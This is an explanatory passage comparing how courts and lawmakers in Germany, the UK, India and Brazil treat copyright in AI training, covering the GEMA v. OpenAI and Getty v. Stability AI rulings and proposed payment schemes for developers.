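In November 2025, a Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that the model contained the lyrics and that this was copying. The exception for text and data mining did not help OpenAI, because it covers copies made for analysis, not a model that retains the lyrics. OpenAI's liability depended on its use of the lyrics, and a song written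 in ten minutes would have had the same protection.

A week earlier, the High Court in London took a different view of what models contain. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an unlawful copy that Stability had imported. The judge rejected this because the model did not store any of the photographs, though Getty later got permission to appeal. What Getty had spent on photographs and Stability on training was irrelevant, but where the training took place mattered a great deal.

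In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access, without giving creators a right to refuse. Developers would have to pay a share of their revenue once they began to earn money from their models, and a central body would distribute it. If the rate were 1%, two developers with $100 million in revenue would each owe $1 million, even if one had spent $5 million on training and the other $500 million. The proposal also makes no adjustment for what creators spent on their works.

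Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that would also require developers to pay for training. The parties would set the amount by considering the developer's size and how far its output competes with the original works. A small company would probably pay less than a large one, so the bill takes some account of what developers can afford. Creators would have more reason to show that a model's output competes with their works than to show how long the works took to make.
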